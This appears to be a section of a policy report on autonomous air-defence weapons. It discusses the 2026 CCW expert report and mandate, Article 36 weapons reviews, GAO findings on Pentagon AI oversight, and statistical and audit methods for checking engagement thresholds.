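The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts worked for three years on elements of a possible agreement. It adopted its report, which is not a treaty, by consensus on 4 September 2026.

It contains no general exemption for defensive weapons. Shortly before the report was adopted, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, recorded the group's understanding of its definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. According to an automatic UN transcript, the definition depends on what a system can do, and the group had declined proposals based on purpose or primary function. Phalanx can identify, select and engage targets by itself, so it is covered even though its purpose is to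 protect a ship. It is probably still covered in semi-automatic mode, because it still has that capability.

In den Bosch also explained that a commander who picks out a particular formation of aircraft counts as having chosen the targets, while one who specifies a class, such as anything low and fast, has left the choice to the system. The Pentagon makes much the same distinction but exempts many local defences from its senior review.

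The main question for a defensive system is what limits its users must set, since being covered does not make a weapon unlawful. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft of that December, called for limits on the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a system may undertake autonomously. It also called on states to ensure that users could deactivate the system in time, that the system could disable or destroy itself, or both. The draft gave no figures for these limits.

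In den Bosch's later summary of the adopted report does not list these limits, so it is unclear how many of them the report kept. A ship's gun should satisfy them fairly easily, since it fires at missiles for seconds at a time and within a few kilometres. A Patriot battery that runs in automatic mode for weeks beside an air corridor would be harder to justify under them.

In den Bosch told delegates that the adopted report requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, and specifies how people are to exercise them (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Türkiye did not read this wording as requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use (United Nations transcript, 4 September).

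The December draft also says states should make sure that a system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without a person's involvement, including by learning as it operates. Software that lowered its own engagement threshold during a raid would probably violate this provision. Türkiye put on record that the final version still permits autonomous functions within limits that a person has already authorised, including for self-protection. On that reading, a captain may switch on a rule for automatic fire that the software is not allowed to change.

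Several provisions became weaker during 2026.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | Restrict use to military objects | Absent from the July draft |
| Making or transferring systems that cannot be used lawfully | States "shall refrain" | The chair deleted the paragraph on 3 September |
| Knowledge of the system | Ensure that its capabilities and limits are understood | Ensure that its use and effects can be understood |

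In den Bosch explained the deletion in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch called the report "significantly watered down" in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

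The change from "are understood" to "can be understood" matters to anyone checking a defence. The watch team on Gettysburg did not know about the ship's IFF fault, but an explanation available somewhere on board might satisfy the later wording, even if nobody had given it to them.

The missing limit on targets would have affected air defence less. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross asked states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Such objects are less likely to turn out to be civilian when the weapon strikes. Most defensive systems would meet this restriction, since they mainly target missiles. It would not have protected flight 655, because the crew of Vincennes thought they were firing at a fighter, which is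 also military by nature.

The Red Cross also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by people or aimed at them. A system that checks an aircraft's speed and altitude probably falls outside that wording even with a pilot inside, but a treaty would have to make this clear.

### Weapons reviews and changed thresholds

National lawyers would have to apply most of these limits. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state carries out this weapons review itself and does not have to publish the result.

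The protocol defines attacks to include acts of violence in defence, so a system that only shoots at incoming threats still needs a review. Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at military targets and limit its effects. The engagement threshold matters for the last question. A gun may be lawful over open sea at a setting that would be unlawful beside an airport, and a reviewer can't judge which uses are lawful without knowing how often the gun mistakes civil aircraft for threats at that setting.

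The United States, Israel and Türkiye are not parties to the protocol, and the United States conducts its reviews under the Pentagon's own rules. Türkiye told the Geneva meeting that the report's paragraph on legal reviews applies to each state only according to its existing obligations.

Article 36 refers to a "new" weapon, means or method, but does not mention software or settings or specify whether a changed threshold requires a new review. Under the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025, states should review any modification with a "significant impact" on how a system identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. By that test, the effect of a change matters more than the amount of code involved. Lowering a gun's minimum target speed enough to include helicopters warrants a new review, even if it takes an operator only a moment. Replacing the program that draws the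 display may not need one, unless the new display changes what crews notice.

Reviewing every adjustment would be impractical in combat. An approved range of settings, as suggested earlier for US senior reviews, would work here too. A new review would be needed only if someone wanted to go outside that range or use the weapon in different surroundings. The same approach would suit Oktenli's recovery rule, because lawyers could examine in advance the conditions under which a weapon regains permission to fire.

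### The mandate agreed in November

The parties to the convention met in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' report. After five days they gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have, Anews reports. A binding protocol remains possible, but nobody has promised one. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

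Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries support binding rules and that opponents include the United States, Russia and Israel. Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Türkiye also opposed a binding instrument. China and Britain asked for a mandate that could win general agreement within the convention.

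The figures for support vary because they measure different things. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, 66 of them parties to the convention. In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiation of an instrument. The General Assembly can pass a resolution by majority, but under the convention one objection can block a decision. The states that oppose binding rules include major users and makers of automated air defences, so a treaty adopted outside the convention without them would not cover many of these systems.

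The Red Cross said states had missed an opportunity. It repeated its call for a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, with restrictions on the rest. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", although the secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

The question of exempting defensive systems could reopen in the next two years. The experts adopted their definition without prejudice to future understandings, and the December draft had expressly mentioned that certain types of system might be excluded. States that rely on Phalanx, Patriot or Iron Dome have an obvious reason to ask for an exemption. Exempting any weapon that fires at missiles would have the same flaw as the exclusion from the five-second minimum, because in several of the documented false engagements the target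 taken for a missile was an aircraft.

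## How a deployed threshold can be checked

*Artificial Intelligence*, a 14 October 2026 report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examines how the Pentagon oversees its AI projects. The auditors surveyed officials from ten projects. Three of the officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. A defensive weapon's threshold may pass its tests but become unsuitable during use, as crews adjust the settings, engineers replace the software and the air traffic overhead changes.

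### What ten projects can show

GAO selected one project from each of ten parts of the Pentagon and ran its survey between June and August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the real number was higher.

| Subject | What the ten officials answered |
|---|---|
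| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some; four had not |
| Requirements in line with the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets | Four said they were not |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it; three did not know |

The tenets are six priorities from a 2021 memorandum, on matters such as testing, oversight and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that a memorandum is weaker than a department instruction. Weapons are a partial exception, because Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the 2022 plan that developed the tenets.

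The six officials who reported risks may have had the better-run projects, since a team that finds no risks may not have looked for any. It is more worrying that three officials didn't know about monitoring, though Czyz said some projects were at an early stage. It is also unclear how far the four projects departed from the tenets, because EconoTimes reports that none of their requirements matched, while KJZZ's wording is weaker.

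GAO cautioned that ten cases cannot show how common these problems are. Even if it had drawn the ten at random, three out of ten would be compatible with a rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% across all projects. The review does show that such gaps exist, but it is also weak evidence about air defence. The closest project described in *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*, a summary of the review in the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty, is a set of sensors that would find and track drones from an armoured vehicle.

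The findings about the oversight office do not depend on the sample. The office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council for sharing solutions between parts of the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and act on staffing. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October.

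### Seven ways to look for an error

Monitoring is only one way to check a threshold, and each method finds some errors and misses others.

| Method | Errors it is good at finding | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Criteria that fail in unusual combinations of speed, heading and height | Anything the modellers left out |
| Real equipment with synthetic tracks | Confusing displays, wrong modes, slow links | Faults in the radar or IFF receiver |
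| Live firing | Faults between radar, launcher and missile | Rare errors |
| New settings without authority to fire | False engagements that nobody thought to test for | Missed threats, unless a real attack comes |
| Replay of recorded tracks | Cases in which old and new settings disagree | Faults that occurred before the recording |
| Configuration log | A setting outside the approved range | An approved setting that is unsuitable |
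| Independent inquiry | What people believed and why | Errors that harmed nobody |

Simulation is the easiest way to check a threshold, because a computer can run millions of tracks overnight. But its results depend on how well the simulated missiles and jets match real ones. DOT&E's *Patriot*, its fiscal year 2013 assessment of the system, repeated an earlier request that the Army conduct a flight test against an anti-radiation missile target to validate its models. Ten years earlier, Patriot had mistaken a Tornado jet for an anti-radiation missile.

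In a test with synthetic tracks, a crew works at real consoles while a computer feeds in simulated objects. This would be a good way to find the fault that Hawley describes in the loss of the Hornet. Testers could put the launchers on standby and the battery in automatic mode, insert a simulated missile, and have someone order the launchers to ready.

Directive 3000.09 calls each combination of settings an operating state. After a software change, testers must look for new states, and a change in how the system moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system. A system with two modes, two launcher settings (ready and standby) and three weapons control statuses has 12 states and 132 possible moves from one to another. A crew could test every state and still miss a dangerous move between two of them. Synthetic tracks also need strict separation from live equipment,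 as NORAD learned in November 1979 when a simulated attack appeared on its warning displays.

Live-fire tests cover the whole chain, but there are few of them. Patriot intercepted seven targets in five flight tests in fiscal 2013. All seven were missiles, so the results don't show how often the system would fire at a friendly jet.

### Trying a setting without letting it fire

A new setting can also run beside the old one on a deployed system. Both receive the same live sensor data, but only the old setting can recommend or start an engagement, while the system records what the new one would have done. This tests the new setting in real traffic and weather, with equipment in its usual state of repair. If the new setting would have fired at a helicopter, engineers can find out why without the test having put anyone in danger.

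The method takes time, and it can't show how the crew would have responded to the new recommendations, because the crew never saw them.

Replay is faster because it uses tracks the system has already recorded. For example, engineers could run 10,000 of these tracks through the old and new settings, then establish what each object was where the two settings gave different results.

| Result of the replay | Tracks | What they were |
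|---|---|---|
| Neither setting fires | 9,940 | Not checked |
| Both fire | 20 | Not checked |
| Only the new setting fires | 35 | 6 hostile drones, 29 harmless objects |
| Only the old setting fires | 5 | 1 hostile missile, 4 harmless objects |

The engineers have to investigate only the 40 tracks on which the settings disagree. The new setting stops five more threats on balance and causes 25 more false engagements. By the cost rule, it is an improvement only if a missed threat is more than five times as bad as a false engagement. A commander told only that the new setting "catches more drones" could not judge whether it is an improvement.

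Replay would be particularly useful for software updates. DOT&E found that the Patriot version it assessed in 2013 performed better than its predecessor against some threats and worse against others, a difference that a single average score could hide.

However, a replay reproduces any errors in the recorded data. If a ship's equipment loses a friendly IFF reply before the recorder stores it, the aircraft will appear silent in every replay. A recording also doesn't show what would have happened after a different decision. If the system fires earlier under the new setting, the attacker might turn away, or the defender might have fewer interceptors for the next track.

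A configuration log records which software, criteria and mode were active at each moment. It would show that a battery had never loaded its Mode 1 codes, but it would probably have shown nothing wrong with Iron Dome's launches at gunfire in 2018. Finding that kind of error requires someone who can question the setting itself, so an inquiry should include people who did not approve the setting. It is also useful to hold more than one inquiry, since the Patriot inquiries reached different conclusions from much the same events.

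### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a system makes a certain error with probability *r* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of *n* trials without an error is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians look for the *r* at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

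Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *r*) ≈ −3. When *r* is small, ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r*, so

*r* ≈ 3/*n*.

After n trials without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. After 300 clean trials, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. The approximation is too pessimistic when there are very few trials, but even with the exact formula, the upper bound on the failure rate is 35% after seven successes, the number Patriot had in 2013.

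A single error in the 300 trials raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, and testers then need roughly 170 more clean trials to bring it back to 1%. If the engineers repair the fault instead, they have a different system, and strictly speaking the count starts again. Deleting the failed trial and keeping the other 299 would count tests of the old system as tests of the repaired one.

The acceptable rate of false engagements depends on how often the system has a chance to make one. If a ship tracks 50 friendly aircraft a day and wrongly engages 1 in 10,000, it will make a false engagement about every 200 days. Thirty such ships would make about one a week. A test that seems demanding may therefore be far too easy for a weapon in wide use.

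The formula ignores what engineers know about the design. If the software contains a simple rule never to fire at anything above 10,000 feet, they can check the code and do not need 30,000 flights to trust the rule, provided that the altitude reading is right. Checking the code works for fixed rules with few inputs. It works much less well for a program that has learned to recognise drones from pictures, because nobody can work out its rule by reading the code.

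### Three hundred tests that amount to ten

The formula also requires each trial to give new information. Suppose testers design ten scenarios and run each one 30 times. If the error depends entirely on the scenario, 300 clean trials give no more information than ten, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%.

In most cases, results from repeats of the same scenario are partly correlated. A common approximation estimates the equivalent number of independent trials by dividing the total number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of repeats per scenario and *ρ* measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

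| Likeness of repeats (*ρ*) | What 300 trials are worth | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

Tests on live traffic can also repeat the same cases. A ship that tests a new setting on 200 tracks a day, with the system not authorized to fire, will collect 30,000 tracks in five months, but many may be the same airliners on the same routes. Testers are likely to learn more from adding a new kind of aircraft than from another month of the same traffic.

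Combat also differs from a test range in ways that more trials cannot correct. On the range, the crew usually knows roughly when a target is coming, the equipment has just been serviced, and few other aircraft are about. DOT&E's outstanding requests to the Army in 2013 included target launches without notice, exercises with large numbers of different aircraft, and test units with a typical mix of skill. Many experienced operators had left for deploying units before the latest test, and crews varied widely in proficiency. DOT&E judged Patriot training inadequate for complex engagements, as it had in the two previous tests.

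The same software and threshold can produce very different error rates in different conditions. Suppose a system wrongly engages 1 in 10,000 friendly aircraft when its IFF works and 1 in 50 when it doesn't. If IFF fails for 1% of aircraft on the test range, the overall error rate is about 3 in 10,000. If it fails for 30% at sea, the rate is about 61 in 10,000, or twenty times as high. Testers should therefore report separate error rates for working and faulty equipment. A commander can then estimate the risk under current conditions, and lawyers conducting a weapons review can judge where the weapon may be used lawfully.

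### A minimal audit record

After a weapon enters service, the best evidence about its threshold is the record it leaves. Directive 3000.09 requires technologies and data sources that the relevant staff can audit, and it requires DOT&E to set standards for collecting data after fielding. It does not specify what an engagement record must contain. Each record would probably need at least the following items, shown with invented entries for a gun that protects a base.

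| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Settings in force | Software version 4.2; automatic mode; weapons tight; minimum target speed 40 metres a second |
| Who changed them | Shift leader lowered the minimum speed from 100 at 02:10, on the base commander's order |
| Sensor inputs | Radar track from 03:14:05 at 55 metres a second; no IFF reply; IFF receiver failed its self-test at 01:30 |
| Recommendation | System classified the track as a hostile drone at 03:14:31 and opened fire at 03:14:33 |
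| Human action | Operator pressed hold fire at 03:14:36 |
| Outcome | 225 rounds fired; none hit; the target was a friendly helicopter |
| Near misses | At 02:40 the gun locked on to another helicopter, and the operator stopped it before it fired |

The full record shows that the gun operated within its setting. Forty minutes after the IFF receiver failed, someone widened that setting to include helicopters, and the crew did not change it back after the first near miss. An auditor who saw only the recorded outcome might blame the gun or praise the operator's reactions.

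In automatic mode, the recommendation and the decision to fire are the same event. In semi-automatic mode, an operator gives the order, so the record also needs to include the time between the recommendation and the order, and what the operator's screen showed during that time. A run of half-second approvals would suggest automation bias, though it might also mean that the cases were easy.

The log should use one clock for all equipment. It should also go promptly to someone outside the unit, because otherwise a crew might have to defend its account with records it could have edited. The Vincennes tapes mattered because they contradicted what the crew sincerely remembered.

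### Why shots alone mislead

Armed forces have an obvious reason to investigate every shot, but much less reason to examine the thousands of tracks at which nobody fired. A good threshold and a bad one can look the same in a record that contains only shots. For example, two bases could each fire ten shots in a year, including two mistaken ones, even if one base has a better threshold.

| | Base A | Base B |
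|---|---|---|
| Shots at hostile objects | 8 | 8 |
| Shots at harmless objects | 2 | 2 |
| Hostile objects not engaged | 0 | 32 |
| Harmless objects in the area | 20,000 | 200 |
| Share of shots that were mistakes | 20% | 20% |
| Share of harmless objects engaged | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Share of threats missed | None | 80% |

Base A has a much better defence, but nobody could tell from the shots. The 18% figure for Patriot in 2003 has the same limitation. Missed threats are the hardest to count, because although an attack that hits the base leaves wreckage, a drone that takes pictures and flies away may never be recorded.

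Storing full sensor data for every track would be expensive, so a base can instead keep a short summary of all tracks, and full data for every shot, every near miss and a random sample of the rest. If the base samples 1 track in 100 and finds three threats that nobody noticed, the best estimate for the year is about 300 such threats. That estimate is rough, but the base could not make one from a record of shots alone.

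Near misses deserve particular attention because they are more common than accidents and often have the same causes. A system can flag them automatically, for example by recording any track that met all but one of the criteria, any recommendation that an operator refused, and any engagement that someone stopped. This is better than relying on crew reports, since a crew that expects blame will probably report fewer near misses. Pooling the records across units also helps, as the Navy found when it traced Gettysburg's IFF fault to other ships.

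### The test office after the cuts

DOT&E, which Congress created in 1983, checks the armed forces' testing and reports to Congress on it each year. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, when 106 were filled. He called some of its functions redundant and expected to save $300 million a year. The order also ended contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The office issued six rounds of layoff notices before a temporary budget law paused layoffs across the government in November. Staffing has since partly recovered.

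The office also shortened its oversight list, which had 173 weapons programmes in May 2025, by later removing 90, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Some had ended or merged with others, and officials decided that the rest no longer needed oversight. If the office added no new programmes, 83 remained. Its 30 civilian staff then amounted to about 0.36 per programme, down from 0.61, so the shorter list did not make up for the staff cuts. This calculation leaves out military staff, contractors and the later recovery.

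GAO reported in June 2026 that the remaining staff had more programmes to assess, some in fields they did not know well. The staff told the auditors that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. The auditors also noted a gap in expertise on electronic warfare, which includes jamming radars and data links. This gap is a problem for air defence, where a false identification often begins with a bad signal.

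Directive 3000.09 still requires the service that owns a weapon to test it realistically after it leaves DOT&E's oversight list, but DOT&E no longer provides an outside check on the test plan and results. That check matters most when the service is in a hurry, and Hegseth said in January 2026 that moving too slowly on military AI was a greater risk than imperfect systems. Breaking Defense does not name the 90 programmes, so it is unclear how many are air defences.

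A larger test office would not guarantee better thresholds. DOT&E reported the weakness in Patriot training after three successive tests, and the Army still had not corrected it in 2013. But the Army had satisfactorily addressed 14 of the office's 21 earlier recommendations, and the public and Congress could read which ones remained.

### What secrecy leaves for outsiders

The same Patriot report shows the limits of that openness. DOT&E stated publicly that the new software performed worse against some threats, but put the details in a classified assessment. The secrecy is justified, because an enemy who knew which threats these were would use them.

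Secrecy can also affect which systems auditors examine. In 2022 GAO found that the Pentagon's inventory of its AI activities left out classified ones. If the count of 378 also excludes them, a sample drawn from it could not include classified weapons.

Much of the audit record could still be public. Without revealing any speed or distance threshold, an armed service could publish how many tracks a type of weapon assessed in a year, how many it engaged, how many of those engagements were mistakes, and how many near misses occurred. Combining the figures from many units would make it harder for an enemy to work out how a particular unit behaves. Outsiders could use the totals to see whether errors were becoming more common.

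A digital fingerprint could help show whether someone had changed a secret setting after its approval. When officials approve a file of settings, software can calculate a short code from the file and a secret random number, and the service can publish the code. The code does not reveal the settings, but changing the file would change the code. Without the random number, an enemy could try every plausible speed limit until one produced the published code. After an incident, an inspector with the right clearance could recalculate the code from the file in use and tell the public whether it was the approved file.

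The method works only if the inspector gets the file that was actually in the weapon, and it proves only that the settings were the approved ones. Judging whether those settings were sensible requires access to both the values and the error rates. In the United States, the people with that access are staff with security clearances in the services, DOT&E, GAO and congressional committees.
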